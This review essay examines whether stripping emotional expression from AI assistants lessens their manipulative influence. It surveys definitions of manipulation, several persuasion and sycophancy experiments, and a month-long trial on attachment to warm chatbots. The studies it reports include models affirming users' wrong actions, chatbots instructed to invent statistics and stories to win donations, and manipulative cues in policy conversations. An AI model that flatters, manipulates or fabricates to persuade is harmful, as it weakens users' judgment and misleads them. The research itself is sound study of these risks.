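# Does removing emotional expression from AI assistants reduce their manipulative influence?

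## What it means to remove emotion from an assistant, and what manipulation is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often use emotional expression, which is wording that conveys feeling or personal closeness, including praise, sympathy, an emoji or a claim to care. Some researchers, developers and lawmakers want assistants to use less of it, partly because it may give assistants undue influence. A user who feels understood may take advice because of that feeling, whatever the quality of the advice. On this view, an assistant with flat affect, a style with little or no emotional expression, would manipulate people less. This argument does not distinguish between how an assistant sounds, what its replies contain, and what users go on to believe or do.

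In an invented example, a woman asks an assistant whether to lend her brother $8,000 to keep his restaurant open. A warm reply might read: "That's such a hard spot to be in, and it shows how much you care about him! I'd lend only what you could stand to lose, and I'd get the repayment date in writing. I'm here if you want to talk it through." A flat reply might read: "Lend only an amount you can afford to lose. Put the repayment date in writing." Both give the same advice. If people who read the warm reply lend a different amount, on average, from people who read the flat one, the tone caused the difference. Several research groups have run experiments of roughly this form.

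### Kinds of emotional expression

The warm reply has several elements that an editor could remove separately. The compliment and the exclamation mark are surface features, to which many assistants would add a greeting and an emoji. "That's such a hard spot to be in" is empathy, a remark about the user's feelings. "I'm here if you want to talk it through" hints at a relationship, so it makes a claim about the assistant. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, recorded both kinds of remark in an audit of six chatbots. Claude, for example, often produced "That must have been hard", which describes the user, and "I'm really glad you shared that", which attributes gladness to a machine. One researcher held all 60 conversations, so the audit provides good examples but not a reliable measure of how common such remarks are.

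Emotional appeals can also serve as arguments. Suppose the assistant adds, "Imagine how you'd feel if he lost the restaurant and you had done nothing." This gives her feelings as a reason to lend, so deleting the sentence changes the case for lending as well as the tone. Such an appeal can also survive a change of style. "Refusal may permanently damage the relationship with your brother" has no warmth in it but could still frighten her into paying. Gloomy language, too, is emotional without being warm. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study that separates a chatbot's attitude from its air of authority and its style of reasoning, reports that pessimistic language can put users in a negative emotional state that makes them more compliant.

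These kinds overlap in real text. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) note that "I'm sorry" conveys emotion, empathy and a sense of self, while "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" needs three edits before it stops sounding like a person. They asked 350 people to mark what seemed human-like in 700 chatbot replies and then rewrite the replies. At least one reader saw feelings or opinions in 46% of the replies, social skills in 42%, cognitive abilities in 40% and a sense of self in 38%.

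Emotional expression is only one kind of anthropomorphic cue, meaning any feature that makes a system seem human. Some of the participants found even "maybe" human-like, because it suggested a mind weighing its chances of being right. A developer trying to make an assistant seem less human might therefore delete the hedges that help users know when to doubt it, while one who removes only emotion would leave them in. There is also no obvious place to stop removing human-like cues, since all language is fundamentally human, as DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*.

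Agreement with the user belongs on none of these lists, although people often count it as warmth. Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement or affirmation, and it can come in any tone. "Lending the full $8,000 is a reasonable decision" is flat in tone, but it is sycophantic if the brother has already defaulted on two loans. "I know how much you love him, but I think this loan is a mistake" is warm and disagrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paired agreeing and disagreeing replies with both a warm and a neutral style. Agreement shifted readers' judgments, while style had no significant effect on them. Training can link warmth and agreement in practice, though neither implies the other.

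### Persuasion, manipulation and trust

Persuasion is a change in someone's belief or attitude caused by a message, whether or not the change is warranted. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgment or exploiting its weaknesses, often covertly, instead of by giving good reasons. Philosophers have not agreed on what all forms of manipulation have in common.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, to manipulate people is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The definition is somewhat awkward to apply to tone, because the woman can see the compliment but may not notice that it made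 the advice feel sounder. That would be enough for manipulation on this account if somebody designed the compliment to have that effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) objects that most people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative even though they are obvious. Susser and his co-authors anticipate this objection and reply that an overt guilt trip is usually an attempt at manipulation that failed to stay hidden. That reply seems strained for nagging, which works openly. The entry describes two other families of theory that handle some of these cases better. They treat manipulation either as trickery, which leads a person into a faulty state of mind such as a false belief or an unfounded fear, or as pressure, which attaches a penalty to refusing without making refusal impossible.

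None of these accounts treats emotion as necessary for manipulation. Susser and colleagues list several methods that don't need it, such as framing facts to favor one interpretation, anchoring a person on a convenient number, or mentioning that most others have chosen a certain way. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate may steer a patient even in a flat voice.

Emotion is not sufficient for manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which are not obviously manipulative even when they teach the viewer nothing new. On the trickery view, whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends on whether the emotion suits the situation. If the brother really has defaulted twice, some fear about the $8,000 is fitting, and a reply that conveys it gives the woman something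 she should take into account. A rule against all emotional appeals would also prohibit that reply.

Definitions written for people also lean on intention, and it is unclear what an assistant intends. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, leave intention out. For them an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

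1. it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behavior, beliefs or preferences;
2. it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
3. it does so in a way likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

An evaluator can apply this test without settling what goes on inside the model. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) includes intent as one of four considerations, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. It uses a thin sense of the word, in which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective. The paper's notion of an incentive is probably more useful for tone. A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward in training. If users rate flattering replies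 higher and a developer trains on those ratings, the system has an incentive to flatter, even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the process of manipulation always does some harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, while harm in the outcome depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result is bad for the person. Their experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the two kinds of harm don't always occur together. In conversations about public policy, they looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and maligning outsiders. Appeals to fear and guilt, the most plainly emotional of the eight, were associated with less movement toward the model's position, while maligning outsiders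 and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, and fear appeals may simply have been more common in conversations with people who were already resisting. Still, they don't support the assumption that emotional cues account for most of the influence.

Reliance means following an assistant's advice in a decision, whether or not the user is convinced by it. The woman might put the loan in writing, for example, without believing that she needs to. Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches how much trust it deserves. Lower reliance is an improvement only when the advice was bad. If a flat tone leads her to ignore sound advice, the assistant has less influence over her, but her trust is worse calibrated.

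### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists have found that people judge each other largely on warmth, the impression that someone is friendly and means well, and competence, the impression that someone is able. Both give a listener some reason to follow advice, since a person who lacks either is a poor one to consult. Users seem to form the same two impressions of chatbots, and wording that improves one can damage the other.

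*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a field experiment on AI travel planning, cites earlier customer service research in which emoticons made an agent seem warmer but less competent. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research finding that emoticons in formal settings lower perceived competence without adding warmth. It also cites evidence that when people are motivated to be accurate, a source who seems competent but cold persuades them more than one who seems warm but incompetent. A person deciding about $8,000 is presumably motivated to be accurate, so removing the exclamation mark and the compliment could make the assistant less likable but more convincing to her.

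### The case for removal and the rival view

The best-known case for removal comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) calls for AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness". It must not claim to have feelings such as shame, guilt or jealousy, or trigger people's empathy by claiming to suffer. He suggests that developers might even build in moments that break the illusion of a person. He worries less about manipulation in the ordinary sense than about many people coming to believe that AI systems are conscious and campaigning for their rights. He also mentions attachment and delusion among users as related problems. He still wants AI to be supportive, and says in the same essay that he is trying to build "the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable". Because he objects to AI claiming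 to have feelings, much of the sympathy in the reply about the loan would probably remain under his proposal.

Bhat and Long go further and object to any simulated empathy that comes without a reminder that the system does not feel. They call the result "affective misinformation", meaning that the user comes away with a false belief about being cared for, even if every factual statement in the conversation was true. They connect this to trust calibration, citing studies in which people placed more trust in agents that were more human-like and deferred to them even when the stakes were high.

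Ordinary users also see the danger. In the interviews for *AI and My Values* (2026), several of the worst cases involved human-like warmth used to persuade, which the paper calls "weaponized empathy". The paper argues that warmth between people comes with some accountability because both sides have something to lose, whereas the AI risks nothing and its user cannot see what the warmth is for.

These are serious arguments, but they mostly show that emotional expression can mislead people. The claim that removing it would leave people less misled needs separate evidence, and there was little when Cheng and colleagues reviewed the proposals in *Dehumanizing Machines*. Of 11 papers that suggested ways to make a system's output less human-like, only five had tested whether the change made it seem less human. Such a test doesn't measure whether users were less influenced.

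The rival view is that an unemotional tone changes the form of an assistant's influence but leaves its strength the same or increases it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how an encyclopedic tone, with frequent references to "studies" and "research", lets users mistake a chatbot's advice for neutral reason or scientific consensus, even on moral and political questions where no neutral position exists. Philosophers make a similar point about human manipulators, that exaggerating an option's merits probably works best on someone who believes the advice is objective. In the experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade*, the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one.

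People who hold either view can agree that warmth influences users. They disagree about what else influences users, and whether those other influences stay the same when warmth is removed.

### A sum over routes

A simple model makes that disagreement easier to handle. Call each way in which an assistant can move a decision a route. Liking is one, and perceived objectivity, meaning how unbiased the user takes the assistant to be, is another; the facts in the reply and its agreement with the user are two more. A change of tone may strengthen or weaken each route, and each route has some pull on the decision. Then:

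**net change in influence = sum over all routes of (effect of tone on the route) × (effect of the route on the decision)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer removes the emotional expression from an assistant. Users' liking for it falls by 0.5 on a rating scale, and each point of liking moves them 2 points toward the assistant's advice, so the effect through liking is −0.5 × 2 = −1.0. Perceived objectivity rises by 0.3, and each point of it moves them 4 points, so the effect through objectivity is +0.3 × 4 = +1.2. The facts and the degree of agreement stay the same, so they add nothing to the change, however strongly they influence users. The total is +0.2, which means users follow the assistant's advice slightly more even though they like it less.

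A small change in the assumed effect of liking could change the sign of that total. If a point of liking raised influence by 2.4 instead of 2, the two routes would cancel out. For a lonely user who has talked to the assistant every night for months, a point of liking might raise influence by 5, and the same edit would then lower influence by 1.3. Both camps could therefore be right about different users, and a single experiment using short conversations with people new to the assistant cannot settle the disagreement.

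The model also simplifies by treating the routes as separate, when one may strengthen another. In their study of sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues found that agreement influenced people more when they saw the adviser as objective. If a flat tone makes an assistant seem more objective, the same amount of unwarranted agreement may do more harm, and the zero entered for agreement in the example would be too low.

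The sum also includes every kind of influence, even persuasion by good reasons. To draw a conclusion about manipulation from it, we have to decide which routes of influence bypass a person's judgment, and perceived objectivity is hard to classify. Trusting an adviser who seems unbiased is sensible if the adviser is unbiased, but a flat tone is very little evidence of that.

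## Experiments that change the tone and keep the message

A researcher can measure the effect of tone by writing one message in two styles, randomly assigning people to read one or the other, and comparing what they believe or do afterwards. This is hard because telling a language model to sound warmer also tends to change its word choice, and sometimes its arguments. Two experiments come fairly close to isolating tone, and three others vary emotional language along with something else. Removing emotion did not clearly make an assistant less influential in any of the five, and in one the plainest assistant was the most persuasive.

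### Tone and belief

That result comes from *Personalized to Persuade*. The researchers recruited 429 people in the United Kingdom, kept 407 after exclusions, and told them about Harborview, a fictional city with worsening floods. A panel of experts had assessed a proposed flood barrier and recommended a budget to cover its risks. Approving the budget would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve it and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned a chatbot, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before deciding on the budget and rating their confidence again.

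Every version of the chatbot used the same prewritten counterarguments and the same template: a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing line that invited the participant to reconsider the budget. Half of the participants received warm replies, which opened by praising the question and included emojis. A separately chosen half received tailored replies, which referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the barrier with analogies from that field. This gave four groups of about 100 people, with replies that were warm, tailored, both or neither.

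The neutral, untailored chatbot lowered average confidence in the experts by 11.5 points, from 66.5 to 55.0. The warm, untailored one lowered it by only 4.0. After adjustment for differences between the participants, the gap was 7.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 14.3. (A confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If it includes zero, the result is not statistically significant.) On these figures, praise and emojis reduced the chatbot's effect by about two thirds.

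Among the tailored chatbots, however, the warm one shifted confidence by 8.2 points and the neutral one by 4.4. Warmth seemed to increase influence here, although the interval for the difference includes zero. Averaged over tailored and untailored versions, warmth reduced the shift by 1.9 points, which is also not significant. The tailored result matters for the proposal to remove emotion because ChatGPT and Claude both store information about their users and adapt their answers to it. The best estimate from this experiment is that removing warmth from such an assistant would slightly reduce its influence. The researchers suggest that personal references suit a warm style and clash with a neutral one, but they did not test this.

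It is also unclear why warmth on its own backfired. After the conversation, the researchers measured emotional trust, or feeling comfortable relying on the chatbot, and competent trust, which in their questionnaire meant seeing it as honest and unbiased. People with more competent trust moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust moved less once the analysis controlled for competent trust. But warmth had no detectable effect on either kind of trust, so trust doesn't seem to explain why warmth backfired. The researchers raise the possibility that the praise made participants suspect the chatbot was trying to win them over, but they did not ask participants whether they had noticed any such attempt.

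The wording may also have contributed. Warm and neutral replies were equally long, but the warm ones were easier to read, even within the bullet points that carried the arguments. When the researchers controlled for readability, the estimated effect of warmth alone shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. Controlling only for length made no difference. Readability did not predict how much the replies persuaded people, and because the warm style made the replies easier to read, the analysis can't separate the effect of warmth from that of readability. The difference in readability does show that the message was not quite the same in both tones.

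Participants rated the neutral, untailored chatbot 4.2 out of 7 for warmth, just above the midpoint, and its warm counterpart 5.4. The experiment therefore compared a warm assistant with a mildly warm one. It did not test an emotionally flat assistant, which might have done better or worse than both.

The small sample is another reason for caution. The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth only if it was about 9.5 points or larger. When a study finds a significant effect smaller than it could reliably detect, the estimate is more likely than usual to be too high. The true harm from warmth in this setting is probably less than 7.7 points.

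### Tone and decisions

Participants also decided whether to approve the budget, and the chatbot's tone made almost no difference to that decision. Among those who first approved it, 57.1% of people with a neutral chatbot and 57.0% with a warm one switched to rejecting it. Across the four groups, the rate ranged from 54% to 60%. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so most of the switching was toward the chatbot's position. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered without a chatbot, so it's unclear how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

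One chatbot lowered confidence nearly three times as much as another but changed no more decisions. The researchers point out that a shift of a few points may be too small to turn a yes into a no. The lack of real consequences may also have mattered, since nobody in Harborview would suffer from a bad choice. For anyone worried about reliance, the decision is arguably the more important outcome. More than half of the people who had sided with the experts stopped doing so after talking to a chatbot that offered no praise, emojis or personal touches. The scenario had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether their decisions got worse.

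Two experiments on charitable giving tested more openly emotional language. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, 360 people in the EU and the UK talked for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. The researchers varied whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The emotional chatbots told personal stories expressing grief or joy, while the rational ones cited statistics and research. Donations did not differ significantly between the emotional and rational chatbots, although the researchers had predicted that emotional appeals would bring in more money. Participants thought the rational chatbots were more competent.

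This experiment tests emotional arguments more than tone, since a story about one animal and a statistic about thousands give different reasons to donate. It also had no emotionally flat condition, because even the rational chatbots were either cheerful or gloomy. In a separate check with 193 people, fewer than half of those who talked to a gloomy rational chatbot recognized it as rational. Every chatbot had instructions to invent realistic data and stories. A rational chatbot with made-up statistics therefore misrepresented the facts as much as an emotional one with a made-up story, so removing the emotion would not have made the chatbots honest.

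The same study is the source of the claim that gloomy language makes people more compliant, but its evidence is thin. Pessimistic chatbots clearly worsened people's mood and lowered their trust. They also raised donations, but the difference was small and only borderline significant (p = .05), and the researchers did not test whether the bad mood caused the giving. A year earlier, *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar appeal on 344 people. Participants gave an average of €5.42 after talking to an optimistic chatbot and €4.82 after a pessimistic one, but the difference was not significant (p = .08). Because the two studies' differences point in opposite directions, they look more like noise around a small effect than evidence that pessimism reliably increases donations.

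Genç and colleagues also showed some participants a picture of a polar bear with two cubs before the conversation, in either a serene or an alarming scene. People who saw no picture donated the most, and those who saw the alarming one donated the least. On average, seeing a picture lowered donations by about €1. The researchers suggest that people may have resented an obvious attempt to work on their feelings, or that polar bears have become a cliché of environmental campaigns. Because the experiment varied pictures rather than tone, the result is only weak evidence about how an assistant should write, but in this case removing emotional material would have increased influence.

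In both donation studies, people who felt closer to the chatbot gave more, by about €1 for each point on a seven-point scale. Someone who already cares about wildlife would probably feel closer to the charity's chatbot and also give more, whatever the chatbot's tone, so this correlation doesn't show that closeness increases donations. In the 2025 experiment, the optimistic chatbot made people feel closer to it, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant.

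Only one of the five experiments involved real customers spending their own money. *Persuasive or Neutral?* tested three versions of the assistant on Tern, a travel-planning service that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version was told to be enthusiastic, like "a charming hotel concierge", and to use emojis. Another was told to be neutral and expressionless, and the third was given no instruction about tone. Between November 2024 and April 2025, 282 people chatted with the assistant. Of the 86 users with the enthusiastic version, 13 subscribed (15.1%), compared with 15 of the 105 with the neutral version (14.3%) and 5 of the 91 whose assistant had no tone instruction (5.5%).

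The enthusiastic and neutral assistants sold subscriptions at practically the same rate. The paper gives a p-value of .024 for the difference, which would make it significant, but this must be an error because the confidence interval printed beside it is centered almost on zero.

The comparison between the neutral assistant and the one with no tone instruction is perhaps more useful, since a developer who removes emotion from an existing product starts from the model's default tone. Users of the neutral version subscribed at more than twice the rate. This is weak evidence, however, because the gap would no longer be significant with one or two more subscribers in the group of 91. Subscribing also shows that people wanted to keep using the service, not that they followed its recommendations. The click rate on recommended places, which is a closer measure of reliance, was about 20% in all three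 groups.

### Tone and agreement

In all of these experiments, the assistant was selling something or arguing a case. An assistant can also influence people by confirming what they already think, which is called sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared the effect of sycophancy with the effect of tone. They first measured how common sycophancy is, and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

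In the experiment on tone, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from such posts. Each read a single reply, which either endorsed what they had done or sided with the Reddit voters. The reply was either warm and human-like, with emotion, informality and personal connection, or neutral and machine-like. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends.

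Agreement raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.07 points (interval 1.75 to 2.39). It lowered their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.34 points. Style had no significant effect on either judgment and did not significantly change the effect of agreement. The researchers conclude that "stylistic modifications are unlikely to be effective as interventions".

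That conclusion seems right for judgments like these. The large effect of agreement shows that participants were paying attention and that a single reply could change their minds, so unresponsiveness can't explain why style had no measurable effect. Half of the participants read each style, so the margin of error for style should be about the same as for agreement, roughly 0.3 points. The experiment could have missed an effect of 0.2 points, but not one close to 2 points. The agreeing replies were also harmful by a reasonable standard, because they moved people's views of their own behavior away from what most outsiders thought of it.

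Style affected one measure of trust. Agreement increased people's belief in the adviser's integrity, but apparently less when the reply was warm. If this holds up, flattery may be more credible without warmth. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and it did not extend to what people believed about the dispute.

The content of the replies better explains why agreement was influential. Agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and deleting the sympathy from such a reply would not add that perspective. A noncommittal reply may not solve the problem either. When the researchers tried out replies that were neutral about who was right, people often took them as approval. An assistant that helps users with their plan without praising them could still seem to endorse it.

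Judgments about an imaginary dispute may be easier to change than judgments about a real one, so Cheng and colleagues had another 800 people discuss a conflict from their own past in an eight-turn live chat. The AI's agreement still made people more certain that they were in the right, by 1.03 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. These effects are at most about half the size of the earlier ones, but the participants had lived through the conflicts and presumably already had firm views about them. The researchers did not vary the style of the live chat, so their most realistic experiment cannot show whether warmth matters when people talk about their own lives.

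### What the null results can rule out

The table gives the main comparison of tones from each experiment, with two rows for the one that measured both beliefs and decisions.

| Study | People compared | Tones | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized to Persuade* | 204 | Warm or neutral, both untailored | Confidence lost in experts, out of 100 | 4.0 points warm, 11.5 neutral |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | 291 | Warm or neutral | Switched to the chatbot's side | 57.0% warm, 57.1% neutral |
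| Cheng and colleagues | 804 | Warm or machine-like | Belief in being right, 1 to 7 | No significant difference |
| *The Bots of Persuasion* | 360 | Emotional or rational | Donation out of €10 | No significant difference |
| Genç and colleagues | 344 | Optimistic or pessimistic | Donation out of €10 | €5.42 optimistic, €4.82 pessimistic, not significant |
| *Persuasive or Neutral?* | 191 | Enthusiastic or neutral | Bought a subscription | 15.1% enthusiastic, 14.3% neutral |

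Most of these are null results, meaning the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A null result leaves open a range of possible effects, and the width of that range depends mainly on the number of participants. For the decision about the flood budget, the counts give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The experiment would almost certainly have shown an effect of warmth that doubled or halved the rate at which people switched, but probably not one that raised it from 57% to 62%.

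The other intervals are also wide. In the 2025 donation study, the effect of optimistic language could have been anywhere from lowering the average gift by about €0.20 to raising it by about €1.40, which is more than a quarter of the pessimistic chatbot's average. In the travel experiment, the odds of subscribing with the neutral assistant could have been anywhere from less than half to twice the odds with the enthusiastic one. Both donation studies used samples planned to detect medium-sized effects, but a change of wording may well have a small effect.

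The experiments make it unlikely that emotional expression accounts for most of an assistant's influence in a short conversation, because assistants influenced people substantially while expressing little or no emotion. A modest effect in either direction remains possible, and it could matter a great deal. If 100 million people ask an assistant for advice and its warmth leads an extra 2% of them to follow a bad suggestion, that is two million more bad decisions, and none of these experiments could have detected an effect that small.

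Researchers can also find no overall effect because different routes of influence cancel out, or because different users are affected in opposite ways. To detect this, they would have to measure each route and compare different kinds of users, which takes far more people than any of these studies had.

### What a single short session may miss

All of these encounters were brief. The fundraising chats lasted three minutes, and half of the travel assistant's users sent it no more than two messages. In the sycophancy experiment that varied style, people read one reply. The flood study took about 12 minutes, including the questionnaires. Liking and attachment have little time to form in such short encounters, so these experiments hardly tested the main way warmth is supposed to influence people.

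A short interaction could even reverse the effect of warmth. Praise from a stranger arguing for something can sound like a sales technique, and people may discount what follows. The same praise might seem natural from an assistant they have used every day for a year. The flood experiment cannot rule this out, since all its participants were using the chatbot for the first time and had no reason to expect to use it again.

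A fixed session also can't show whether tone affects how much people use an assistant. A warm assistant that is no more persuasive in each conversation could still have more influence overall if people came back to it more often or told it more about themselves. In *Persuasive or Neutral?*, users of the enthusiastic assistant didn't write more messages than users of the neutral one, but their messages were about 11 words longer. Those longer messages may have contained more personal detail, which an assistant could use to tailor its arguments. In the imagined disputes, people were more willing to return to an adviser that agreed with them, and its style had no significant effect on their willingness. However, those participants had read only one reply and were predicting what they would do.

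The topics also limit the results. Most participants were dealing with a fictional city, a fictional charity or somebody else's quarrel, so they had little to lose. The emotional expression consisted only of praise, emojis, enthusiasm and sad stories about animals, which are easy to put into a prompt. Critics of warm assistants worry most about sympathetic replies to someone who is frightened, grieving or alone and has come to depend on the system. None of these experiments gave people in that position the same advice in both a warm and a flat voice.

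## Attachment and repeated use

People who talk to a warm assistant every weekday for a month become more attached to it than people who talk to a cold one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found this in a trial with 2,028 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The trial is the best evidence that removing warmth reduces one kind of influence. The single-session experiments were too short to detect this difference in attachment.

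### A dial for warmth

The researchers used a steering vector to vary warmth in small steps and stop users from changing it. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one trait by a chosen amount. Instructions in the prompt are poorly suited to small adjustments, and a user can usually override them by asking the assistant to talk like a close friend.

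A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues had several language models write thousands of paired replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then trained a new list of numbers, v, to go into one middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Training adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite. The rest of the model stayed the same. Once v is fixed, a single number, λ, sets the dose:

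**steered activations = original activations + λ × v**

At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. The trial used five settings, from −1 (cold, formal and relationship-avoiding) through −0.5, 0 and 0.5 to 1 (the most relationship-seeking). In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. The model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent. Users also had little power to change the steered model's style. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given their style by a prompt dropped by about 4 points.

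However, the vector controls more than emotional expression. At warm settings, the model also used humor, showed a distinct personality, claimed lived experience and disclosed more about itself as the conversation went on. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Any difference between the warm and cold groups could therefore come partly from how often the model agreed with participants.

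### Four weeks of conversation

Each participant talked to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Half of them, chosen at random, discussed emotional and personal topics, while the others debated UK policy. The researchers also randomized whether each participant's model remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of participants stayed to the end. The table compares the average of the two warm settings with the average of the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

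| What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |

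The researchers call this sadness "separation distress" and use it as their main measure of attachment. According to these figures, people who used a cold model were less attached to it and found it just as helpful. This supports the proposal to remove emotion, because it suggests that a developer could reduce attachment without making the assistant seem less useful.

The effect on reliance is much smaller and only just statistically significant. The measure also covers both wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second is reliance in the usual sense. The topic of conversation mattered more than the model's warmth, since people who discussed their personal lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy. An emotionally flat assistant that people consult about their marriages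 may well guide more decisions than a warm one used for political arguments.

In the sum over routes, attachment affects a decision only to the extent that attached people follow advice more. Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of tone on attachment quite precisely, but their only evidence on whether attached people follow advice more comes from those self-reports. They did not test whether attached users believe more false claims. They also ran weekly persuasion tasks, in which the AI discussed moral dilemmas with participants or talked to them about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but they left the results for a separate paper.

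One belief did change after a month with a warm model. People were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, although most still thought they were not. Among a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single session, warmth had made no significant difference to this belief a month later. These results support Suleyman's worry that human-like behavior will convince people that AI is conscious, and they suggest that this happens mostly through repeated contact.

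### Liking less and wanting more

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 12 more sessions, but the ratings might equally have leveled off.

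Developers often train assistants on users' ratings of single conversations. Those ratings would overstate how much people want warmth in the long run, so a company that tested a colder assistant for one afternoon would probably overestimate how many users it would lose.

Attachment, by contrast, grew over the four weeks. Separation distress rose in every group, and faster with warm models, mostly in the final week when participants were about to lose access. Over the same period, participants felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which separates liking from wanting because people sometimes keep wanting what they no longer enjoy. They classified participants by whether their liking and wanting were rising or falling. Overall, 23% liked the AI less over time but became sadder about its absence, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency.

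The pattern was more common with warm models. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use for the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one extra person to be affected:

**number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)**

The number needed to harm was 23, so the risk was about 4 percentage points higher with a warm model than with a cold one (roughly 25% of people instead of 21%). It was 11, or about 9 percentage points, when people who discussed personal matters with a warm model were compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

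"Harm" is a strong word for this, because the classification depends only on whether two ratings rose or fell. Someone whose ratings barely moved could still count as showing signs of dependency. Over the month, the warm models had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. They improved people's mood by 2.5 points right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. The trial gives good evidence that warmth makes people more attached, but none that the attachment hurt them. Its participants came from the general population, and people in a mental health crisis might react quite differently.

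### The peak at moderate warmth

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. The researchers suggest that people are put off when a machine shows too much emotion or claims to have lived a life.

The effect of removing warmth therefore depends on how warm an assistant is to begin with. A companion app at the far end of the scale could become more appealing, and its users more attached, if its developer toned it down to a moderate level. General-purpose assistants start lower. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28, which is fairly close to the peak. Scores rose over those years. Making such an assistant colder should reduce attachment, but it is less clear by how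 much, because the trial mainly compared warm models with cold ones and no group used a model at exactly today's level.

People who said goodbye to the coldest model were more likely to feel worse about it afterwards than people who said goodbye at other settings. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so staying took extra time for no extra pay. 44% chose to say goodbye, and people were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study, so other differences may have contributed. Among people who said goodbye, 15.8% of those with the coldest model felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with between 2.0% and 3.5% at the other four settings.

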